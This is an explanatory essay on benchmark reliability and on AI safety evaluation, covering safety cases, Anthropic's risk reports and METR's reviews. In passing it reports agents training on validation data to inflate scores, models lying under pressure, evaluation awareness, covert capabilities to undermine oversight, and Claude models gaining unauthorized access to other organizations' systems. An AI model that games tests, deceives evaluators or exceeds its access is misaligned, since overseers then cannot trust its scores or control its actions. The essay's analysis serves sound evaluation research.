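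Other reformers want to strengthen central testing. A 2025 paper, *Position: Benchmarking Is Broken*, calls for a unified, continually updated and quality-controlled system, and argues that AI evaluation should be at least as careful as university entrance exams. Such a system could make it harder for developers to choose flattering tests. It would also give whoever runs it more power over what researchers work on, and it would not make it easier to publish papers whose value can't be measured by a score.

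## When a leaderboard result can be trusted

Because a leading score matters so much, researchers have good reason to try one model after another on the same test set until something wins. Hardt and Recht repeat statisticians' advice to keep test data in a "vault" until the end of the analysis, but machine learning researchers put their test sets on the internet. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, not counting the trial runs behind each paper. Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, and his 2025 book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examines why reusing test sets didn't ruin the field.

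### A million models on one test set

Reuse alone does little damage. Suppose researchers choose k models before seeing any test results, then score them all on the same n examples. The union bound covers them just as it covered the million spam filters, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every score is within

ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

of that model's true error. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, going from one model to a million widens this margin only from 1.4 percentage points to 3.

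In practice, researchers see a score, change the model and try again, so later models depend on the test data and the formula no longer applies. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how misleading scores can then become, using an attack that learns nothing from the training data. In a contest with yes-or-no labels, an entrant submits random guesses many times. Each submission gets about half the labels right, but some do slightly better by luck. The entrant keeps those that scored above 50% and takes a majority vote among them on each test case.

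With 4,000 test labels, the submissions that the entrant keeps are right about 50.6% of the time on average. A majority vote among them combines these small advantages, so after 1,000 random submissions it should match about 61% of the test labels, although it would get only 50% of new cases right. For 1,000 models fixed in advance, the formula allows an error of less than 4 points, but here the error is 11 points. This false progress is called adaptive overfitting, and it comes from adjusting models in response to repeated scores on the same test set.

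According to *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017), if certain computing problems are as hard as researchers believe, no efficient scoring method can stay accurate for more than about n² models chosen using earlier scores, where n is the number of test examples. Organizers therefore can't fully prevent overfitting to the test set by changing how they report scores.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt avoided this limit by guaranteeing an accurate score only for the best model so far, which is all a leaderboard needs. Their algorithm, the Ladder, uses a fixed step, such as one percentage point.

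1. The organizer publishes the first entry's error, rounded to the nearest step.
2. For each later entry, the organizer computes the error privately.
3. If it beats the published best by more than one step, the organizer publishes the new error, rounded.
4. Otherwise, the organizer just repeats the old best.

With a one-point step and a best published error of 20%, an entrant whose model has 19.4% error sees "20%", and one whose model has 18.7% error sees "19%". Most of the attacker's random guesses now get the same reply, so the attacker can't tell which ones were slightly lucky. The best score can improve only about 100 times, no matter how many entries are submitted, so the number of possible feedback histories is small enough for a union bound to cover them all.

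With a well-chosen step, the published best score after k entries on n examples is off by at most about (ln k / n)^(1/3), ignoring constants. For a million entries and 10,000 examples, this bound is about 11 points. It is much looser than the 3 points for models fixed in advance, but it holds whatever strategy the entrants use. When the organizer publishes every score, the possible error grows like √(k/n), so the guarantee becomes useless once there are as many entries as examples.

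Blum and Hardt also tried a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size on 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, the machine learning competition platform. Even with this protection, the leaderboard was nearly the same as under Kaggle's usual method. They suggested that researchers may often follow the Ladder without knowing it. A researcher who uses the test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best is doing roughly what the algorithm does.

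### Rebuilding the test sets

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked for adaptive overfitting by making new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They took images from the same sources as the original test sets and gave labelers the same instructions. Then they tested models from the previous decade on the new images. The table shows the percentage of images that some of these models classified correctly.

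| Model | Original test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, early deep network | 88.5% | 77.5% |
| ImageNet, best model on original test | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

All the models did worse on the new tests, but their order barely changed. Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop. Bad luck in drawing the new images could account for only about one point. Adaptive overfitting should have inflated the newest models' scores most, because researchers had developed them after more rounds of tuning on the old test. Their lead over older models would then have shrunk on the new test. Instead, each point gained on the original CIFAR-10 test corresponded to 1.7 points on the new one, and each point gained on the original ImageNet test to 1.1 points.

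That left the third explanation, that the new images were slightly harder. To see how much the choice of images mattered, Recht and colleagues built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of correctly labeled images. They varied only how often workers had picked each image as an example of its class. Average accuracy was 14 points higher on the easiest set than on the hardest.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later explained most of the ImageNet drop in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the new images to the old ones by how often workers picked them, but they estimated these rates from small groups of workers, and errors in the estimates made the new set harder than intended. Correcting for this left about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained. Some of that could still be adaptive overfitting, since Recht and colleagues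 could not rule out a kind that inflates every model's score equally.

Kaggle contests are a cleaner test of overfitting. Like Netflix, Kaggle scores the leaderboard on a public part of the test set and chooses the winner on a private part. It usually shuffles the cases before splitting them, so a difference in difficulty can't explain a large gap between the two scores. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 contests and found little sign of adaptive overfitting. Even among the best submissions, any effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy.

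Most of the exceptions had an obvious flaw. One contest had only 400 public and 100 private test cases. In another, the organizers split brain recordings by person instead of shuffling them. Kaggle limits how often entrants can submit, so these results are weaker evidence about unlimited reuse of a test set.

### Why reuse did so little harm

One explanation is that winning models are easy to describe. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) proposes estimating overfitting from the length of the shortest description that would let an expert rebuild the model without knowing any test results. If 20 yes-or-no choices are enough, there are only about a million possible winners, and the earlier formula gives a margin of 3 points on 10,000 examples, however many scores the researchers saw. This works only if the list of choices was fixed before anyone looked at the test data.

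Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested this idea in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, using AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude. On eight datasets, one agent developed models for up to several hundred rounds, checking each against the same validation set. A second agent summarized the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens (word fragments). A third, which had never seen the validation set or the first agent's code, tried to rebuild the model from the summary. In 38 of 41 cases, the rebuilt model was nearly as good as the original or better.

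In another experiment, Bertran and colleagues told the first agent only whether each model beat the previous best. The agent did at least as well as when it saw exact scores, which suggests it had made little use of the extra detail. But when they gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximize the score by any means, the agents overfitted, often by training on those examples. The resulting gains in score disappeared when a new agent tried to rebuild the models from a short summary. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that Claude might have memorized parts of the datasets in its original training, which would give it information that their restrictions didn't control.

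Reusing validation data is sometimes harmful. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, studied programs that try many training settings and keep whichever scores best on validation data. They saw no overfitting from this selection in about 60% of runs. In the rest it was usually mild, but the chosen settings sometimes did worse on new data than the defaults.

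### Why rankings outlast scores

Recht and colleagues used a simple model to show how a ranking can survive when every score changes. Each classifier has a skill s, and each image has a difficulty. The chance of a correct answer rises with skill and falls with difficulty. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a classifier's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

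where Φ converts its input into a probability between 0 and 1 and always increases. With σ = 1 and μ = 0, classifiers with skills 2 and 1.5 score 92% and 86%. Raising μ to 0.5 makes the images harder, and the scores fall to 86% and 76%. The better classifier stays ahead and loses less, as in the replication. Recht and colleagues offered this as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

Shared mistakes also make comparisons more precise, so a ranking can be more certain than either score. Suppose two classifiers each get about 20% of 10,000 images wrong, which gives each score a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points. They disagree on only 200 images. The first is right on 130 of those and the second is right on the other 70. The remaining 9,800 images don't affect the first classifier's lead, which is 0.6 points. That lead is smaller than either score's margin of error, but two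 equally good classifiers would split 200 disagreements this unevenly less than once in 10,000 times.

The order of the top submissions may still be due to chance. Blum and Hardt used the private data to compare the ten best public submissions in the photo-quality contest. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that only the submissions ranked eighth and ninth differed significantly from the first.

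The skill model also assumes that a single number describes how good a classifier is. This was a reasonable approximation for image classifiers that had all trained on the same photographs. It works less well for language models, which differ in their training data and in the tasks they do well.

### Tests that leak into training

Language models train on huge amounts of web text, and outsiders usually can't check what it included. Hardt compares this to an exam in which a weaker student may have crammed harder. One remedy is to give every model the same practice before the test. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), two mathematics benchmarks ranked models differently at first, but the rankings became much more similar after each model had practiced.

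A more direct problem is contamination, in which test questions or close equivalents end up in the training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched part of the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", which pose essentially the same problem in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a harder set from the programming contest site CodeForces. Developers usually filter out test questions by looking for matching text, but no single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

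To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on data in which about four items in 10,000 were duplicates of questions from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points even on MuSR questions that had no duplicates in the training data. With heavier training on duplicates, Olmo 3 gained about 20 points on MuSR but nothing on a related test of detective puzzles. This is a weak check, because its score on the puzzles was close to guessing. The experiment shows that contamination can raise scores, but it doesn't show that Olmo's own MuSR score is inflated, since they found no MuSR duplicates in the Olmo data they searched.

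Replacing the test questions might not expose this problem. Recht and colleagues could detect memorization of particular images by collecting new ones, but here training on some questions helped with others of the same kind, so the inflated score could carry over to new questions written in the same style. A better check is a different benchmark meant to measure the same ability.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that easy questions are more likely to leak because more copies of them circulate. As models improve, they stop differing on the easy questions. If all the leading models answer the same 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, their ranking depends on the other 50. Organizers can keep adding questions that current models get wrong, but researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems proved that progress on such dynamic benchmarks can stall after a few rounds.

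### Publishing the best of 27 attempts

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, so there are no fixed questions to leak. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, and a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time.

Chatbot Arena let companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 unpublished models there shortly before releasing Llama 4. Because every score includes some luck, the highest of several is too high on average, even if the models are identical. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the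 best of 27 identical models would typically score about 20 points too high.

Singh and several coauthors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores were within each other's margins of error. That is true, but a company exploits exactly such random differences when it publishes only its best score. LMArena had a better objection to Singh and colleagues' simulation of the benefit of private testing. The results depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ, and the paper gives inconsistent figures, a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

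As of April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* policy still lets companies test several versions of a model privately. If a model was tested before release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Those votes serve as a fresh test set, so they remove the benefit of luck, but not the benefit of choosing the version whose style voters like best. That style may or may not make the model more useful elsewhere.

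### Combining many tasks

Many language-model benchmarks combine results from dozens of tasks into one ranking. Hardt compares this to an election in which each task votes on the order of the models. As with elections, no method of combining the votes is perfect, and a ranking can change for reasons unrelated to the leading models.

Suppose a benchmark ranks models by their average position on three tasks. Model A beats model B on the first two, and B beats A on the third, so A leads. Then two weaker models enter, finishing last on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A's positions are now first, first and fourth, an average of 2, while B's are still second, second and first, an average of 1.67. B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can reorder the top contenders in this way, and that benchmarks with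 more varied tasks are more sensitive to such irrelevant changes.

Averaging the scores themselves would avoid this problem, but someone would then have to decide how many points on a law exam are worth one point on a programming test. A user who only needs a programming assistant would do better to look at the programming score.

### From a ranking to a claim about safety

A clean, precise score can still lack construct validity if the test measures the wrong thing. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat construct validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score, so one benchmark can support some conclusions and not others. A score on held-out photographs supports a claim about similar photographs if the sampling assumptions hold. A claim about image recognition in general needs further evidence that the photographs represent that task and that other ways of testing it give similar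 results.

Many benchmark creators provide little of this evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by 29 experts. Among the benchmarks that defined what they were measuring, 48% used a contested definition. The reviewers give the example of "harmlessness", a common target of alignment benchmarks. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Reused exams can also mislead. Questions from a mathematics contest that bans calculators use numbers chosen to be easy to work with, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers.

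Suppose a benchmark ranks four models by how often they comply with dangerous requests, and the rates are 9%, 6%, 4% and 2%. Even if the ranking is correct and holds up on new requests, the best model still complies with one request in 50. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

The models may also share a weakness that the benchmark doesn't test. If all four comply with any request in a certain language, the ranking won't show it, and adding such requests to the benchmark might leave the order unchanged. Shared mistakes make rankings more stable, but they are especially dangerous for someone who picks the top model and assumes it is safe.

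Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that scores can guide a choice between models for real use only if they reflect the consequences of that choice. A safety benchmark therefore has to cover the harms that matter and weigh them sensibly. The models also have to behave in use as they did in the test, which is doubtful if they can detect that they are being tested. Someone must then decide whether a 2% compliance rate is low enough. That depends on what people could do with the answers, so knowing that three other models did worse isn't enough to decide it.

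## How AI safety research came to argue from tests

Some of the first people to work on AI safety full-time worried about machines far more capable than any that existed. They had no such machines to test, so they looked in advance for mathematics that would apply to them. Tests that count how often a model complies with dangerous requests came later.

### From foundations to experiments

The best-known group of this kind was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under another name. In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), its director, Nate Soares, argued that researchers should first ask how they would solve the problem with unlimited computing power. In chess, for example, Claude Shannon pointed out in 1950 that a machine could play perfectly by following every possible line of play to the end of the game. No computer could finish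 that calculation, but programmers then knew what their practical programs had to approximate. Soares thought nobody could write even an impractical program like this for a machine that reliably does what people want.

Evidence in this tradition was a proof or a counterexample. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied how to design an agent that would let people switch it off. In one proposal, the agent pursues a normal goal U_N unless someone presses the off button, and a shutdown goal U_S if someone does. In the second case it also receives a bonus of

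E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed]

The bonus makes the two outcomes equally valuable to the agent, so it has no reason to block the button, but also no reason to keep it working. If the agent builds a second machine to help with its task, it will leave out an off switch whenever adding one takes any effort or resources. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements.

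They reached this result without building anything, but it concerned an agent whose goal was written as a formula. The deep networks that scored best on benchmarks at the time contained no such formula, so their engineers could not easily use the result.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley took an engineering approach and wrote about accidents with ordinary machine learning. Their main example was a cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because its reward doesn't take vases into account, or earn a perfect score for tidiness by hiding the mess from its camera. They listed five such problems and proposed experiments for each. To study side effects, researchers could reward a simulated agent for moving a block through a room full of vases, change the layout every time, and see whether the agent learns to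 leave the vases intact.

The next year Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind built tests like these in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). Each is a tiny video game with a reward that the agent learns from, and most have a second score, hidden from the agent, that measures the behavior the researchers care about. In one game a supervisor punishes the agent for taking a shortcut but is missing from some rounds, and the agent should behave the same way whether or not the supervisor is there. Two standard learning algorithms earned high rewards in games with a hidden score but generally did poorly on that score.

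### A call for metrics

By 2021, some safety researchers were recommending that their field use benchmarks, as the rest of machine learning did. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini et al., 2021) set out research directions under four headings: robustness, monitoring, alignment and the safety of the wider systems in which people use AI. Hendrycks had already created several popular benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that became a standard measure of language models' knowledge.

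In *A Bird's Eye View of the ML Field* (2022), Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued that machine learning researchers make progress on what they can measure, so people who want safer systems should turn their concerns into metrics that others can try to improve. A metric is practical for a small field because a graduate student can work on it without first accepting any argument about superintelligence. Hendrycks and Woodside also warned that, because bigger and better-trained models improve on most tests, researchers might do ordinary capability work and call it safety. They asked for research that improves safety relative to general ability.

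### Safety scores that track capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), a group that included Hendrycks, checked how many safety benchmarks met that standard. In *Safetywashing*, they first gave dozens of language models a single capability score. This was a weighted average of results on ordinary benchmarks, with the weights chosen to capture as much as possible of the variation between models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A standard formula for n models is

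ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models have the same order on both lists except that the third and fourth change places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. A benchmark with that result would reveal little about the models that their capability scores did not already show.

Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability, including scores on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. The correlation was low for others, including some tests of whether a model resists deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were clearly less safe. Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" to describe developers presenting general improvements as progress on safety. They recommended that benchmark creators report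 the correlation and design tests that measure safety separately from capability.

A safety benchmark can be accurate even if its scores correlate highly with capability. More capable models may really repeat fewer misconceptions, which would benefit users. But the benchmark can't then show that safety work caused the improvement, or that a safety problem would remain solved in a model with different aims. A low correlation isn't enough to show that a benchmark measures what it should, because random scores would also be unrelated to capability.

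Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) applied this lesson to honesty in *The MASK Benchmark*. A model can give a false answer because it is lying or because it is mistaken, and a test like TruthfulQA counts both as failures. To separate them, researchers using MASK ask each question twice, first neutrally, to find out what the model believes, and then in a situation that gives it a reason to say something else, such as writing publicity for a company with a scandal to hide. They count a lie only when the second answer contradicts the first. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and many leading models lied often under pressure.

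### Tests that trigger decisions

Companies began to use a different kind of test to decide what to release. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*. The center tested whether the model could copy itself to new computers, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, and found it ineffective at this. The testing team later became METR, an independent nonprofit.

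In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues recommended evaluating whether powerful models are able to do serious harm and whether they are inclined to. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company named levels of dangerous ability and promised stronger safeguards for any model that reached them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within a year.

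When developers test a model against a capability threshold, they hope for a low score and compare it with a level they chose in advance, whereas a leaderboard compares models with each other and favors high scores. A model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can do so. Failure is weaker evidence, because the model may be unable to do the task or the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time.

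### Habit or necessity?

Safety researchers may have turned to tests because they came from machine learning, where people argue from tests. They may also have done so because capable models had arrived and nobody had a theory that applied to them.

Careers and publication venues support the first explanation. Several researchers who wrote *Concrete Problems* were working in the laboratories that led deep learning, and its first author, Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic. Hendrycks made capability benchmarks and safety benchmarks by similar methods, and *Safetywashing* appeared in the NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks. Hendrycks and Woodside explicitly recommended metrics because metrics had worked in the rest of machine learning. The timing of the gridworlds also supports this explanation, since researchers built these benchmarks in 2017, when no model was capable enough to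 need a safety test before release.

The second explanation accounts better for what happened after 2022. Christiano had trained in theoretical computer science, and the Alignment Research Center kept working on theory, but it also set up the team that tested GPT-4. A company with a release date needs an answer about a particular model. Classical learning theory offered only vacuous bounds on average error, and MIRI's work had produced well-defined open problems but no method a company could apply. In December 2020 MIRI reported that a separate, mostly unpublished research effort begun in 2017 had also largely failed. Some researchers, including those working on the learning-theoretic agenda, kept looking for theorems, but they had nothing ready for GPT-4.

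Safety researchers probably test models because they lack a theory of them, and they use public datasets, single scores and rankings because of their background in machine learning. Engineers in other fields also test things they can't fully analyze, but they don't usually rank them on a leaderboard. This conclusion rests on dates and a few people's careers. Interviews and archives of the kind Koch and Peterson used for machine learning would test it better.

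### From a result to a safety case

Engineers in those other fields have a standard way to get from test results to a decision. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, British regulators began to require a safety case from every offshore operator. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It is a close relative of the assurance case in NIST's glossary. Suppose a company wants to release a language model that is good at programming. Part of its safety case might look like this:

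- Claim: the model will not enable an unskilled person to break into a well-defended corporate network.
- Argument: a break-in requires both getting into the network and moving through it unnoticed, and the model cannot do the second.
- Evidence: in 60 attempts on practice networks, the model never did.
- Assumptions: the practice networks are no harder than real ones, the testers got the model's best work, and nobody will later give it much better tools.

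Writing the assumptions down lets a reviewer challenge each one. If the practice networks turn out to be unusually hard, the record of 60 failures is still accurate, but it no longer supports the claim.

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sorted arguments that advanced AI is safe into four types. A developer can argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy enough not to try, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The argument from trustworthiness depends largely on successful alignment training.

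A safety case can also become paperwork for a conclusion that people have already accepted. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found the Nimrod's safety case full of errors. He blamed a general assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for thirty years.

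### Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic's first document of this kind was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), written as practice for obligations the company expected under its own policy. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) covering its models as of July 15. These included Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable system called Model 2. The company did not plan to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

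The first part of the report covers misalignment. Anthropic counts a computation inside a model as misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. Honest mistakes don't count. The company considers eight ways misalignment could lead to a catastrophe, such as a model undermining safety research or corrupting the training data of future models.

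Anthropic divides the risk into three parts. Known misalignment is the kind it has reason to believe exists. Unknown misalignment is either pervasive, so that it would show up across a broad range of situations, or context-dependent, so that it appears only in narrow ones. The risk from each part is the probability p that such misalignment occurs, times the expected harm h if it does, times the fraction u of that harm that nobody prevents. The total is

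R = p₁h₁u₁ + p₂h₂u₂ + p₃h₃u₃

Anthropic fills in these terms with verbal judgments.

| Kind of misalignment | Before mitigation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

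Two further claims address what the formula leaves out. Claim 7 is that the eight pathways are sufficient, and Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

Most of this argument depends on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities," the ability to undermine Anthropic's methods for overseeing them. If the claim is true, Anthropic would probably have seen signs of any serious misalignment, so the absence of such signs is reassuring. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 did.

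One false assumption can greatly increase a risk's contribution to the formula's total by affecting two factors at once. Suppose pervasive misalignment has a 1% probability and would cause 100 units of harm, half of which would be mitigated. It then adds 0.5 units to the total. If the models can hide more than Anthropic thinks, clean results are weaker evidence, so the probability might really be 4%. Staff would also be less likely to intervene in time, so 90% of the harm might get through. The contribution would then be 3.6 units, about seven times as much.

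In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the document, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts several of the claims but finds the arguments weaker than expected. He objects to Claim 6 because pervasive misalignment, if it existed, would by definition have escaped notice, so it is hard to see how anyone would have mitigated it. Another of his objections resembles the rule about held-out data. Anthropic chose the eight pathways and then worked out an answer to each. Its success with those eight would be good evidence about other threats only if it had prepared its defenses without knowing which eight it would face.

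Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low." It wrote that the argument probably still supported "very low," but that it had chosen the higher rating out of caution, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Two weeks earlier, it had disclosed three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

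Mowshowitz points out that the higher rating follows from Anthropic's own claims, because if deliberately engineered misalignment alone carries a "low" risk, the total risk can't be "very low." He would rate it "medium," but notes that the terms have no strict definitions. An earlier correction illustrates how little separates them. In June Anthropic (2026) changed the summary of the system card, the document that describes a new model and its test results, for Mythos 5 because the summary gave the alignment risk as "low" when the body gave it as "very low." Seven weeks later the company raised its rating to "low."

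Another revision shows how a failed assumption can weaken a safety case. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's bioweapon filters had been off for eleven months in exchanges with contractors. In February, Anthropic had rated one of its weapons-related risks "very low." It changed that rating to "low" after discovering that a safeguard it had thought was in place was partly missing, though the models had not changed.

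### Would a dangerous model have looked different?

The blogger nostalgebraist raised a more basic problem in a comment on the system card for Claude Opus 4, an earlier model. He doubted that the model was deceptive, but the card gave him little reason to, because a company that had wrongly cleared a deceptive model might have published much the same document.

The value of a reassuring safety report depends on how likely the tests were to catch a bad model, which the number of clean results does not show. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerously deceptive, and that a safe model would produce a reassuring report 90% of the time. If a deceptive model would produce one 80% of the time, the report lowers the reader's estimate only to about 4.5%. If a deceptive model would produce one just 10% of the time, the report lowers the estimate to about 0.6%.

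Anthropic addresses this partly by deliberately training some models to misbehave and checking whether its tests detect them. The results are direct evidence of how well the tests work, though a model that researchers made misaligned may differ from one that became misaligned by accident.

### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed these arguments since the pilot report. Its reviewers have agreed each time that the risk was low or very low, but their reasons have often differed from Anthropic's.

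METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed three main claims about Claude Opus 4. METR agreed that the model was unreliable at complex tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work. It mostly agreed that the model couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and that the model was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations. METR thought Anthropic had been too vague about which tasks counted as complex. A model might need little or no written reasoning to act on a simple bad motive, so its written reasoning could look innocent. METR considered this unlikely in Opus 4, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because of the model's limited abilities.

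The review also changed the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of the issues in the draft. METR had access to unpublished documents and interviews with staff, and it judged the redactions in the public version reasonable.

By February 2026 Anthropic had changed its argument. In its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, the first claim was about what to expect given experience with earlier models and training, the second was about the results of its alignment tests, and limited reliability on complex tasks had become part of the third. METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) in March. The reviewers again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible," but they found several of the supporting claims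 weak. Their main concern was evaluation awareness, since a model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than usual. They also knew of some minor misbehavior that the alignment tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This record is useful evidence against conspicuous failures, but much weaker evidence against slow sabotage of research, which might take months to show any effect. It also can't have supported the decision to release the model, because it didn't exist until afterwards. METR stated openly how much it was relying on this record, which the Nimrod safety case had not done with its own.

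METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR objected to the small sample and to the coarseness and framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no." The argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

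METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. This was the second time in three months that METR had agreed with Anthropic partly because of evidence that nobody could have had on release day.

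In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

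In Clymer and colleagues' terms, METR accepted an argument from inability, while Anthropic also offered arguments from control and trustworthiness. An argument from inability gets weaker as models become more capable, and nothing in METR's review suggests that the other two were ready to replace it. But Jurkovic and colleagues called the review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so Anthropic's safeguards could be better than its case for them.

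The evidence that models could not do AI research was already weakening. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low" but with less conviction, because models scored too high on its best task-based tests for those tests to reveal further progress. A newer test measures what share of past problems in Anthropic's research a model can trace to their cause. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%.

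Anthropic's policy also sets an early-warning threshold, which is reached when AI has doubled the pace of AI progress from what it was before AI helped with the work. Anthropic believed its models had not reached it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

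### Who gets to check

Anthropic could veto publication of the October review, though it made no redactions. It then changed the terms. Akinai (2026) wrote in a Japanese news report that, under the new terms, six METR staff had received office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company had no veto over publication of their risk analysis.

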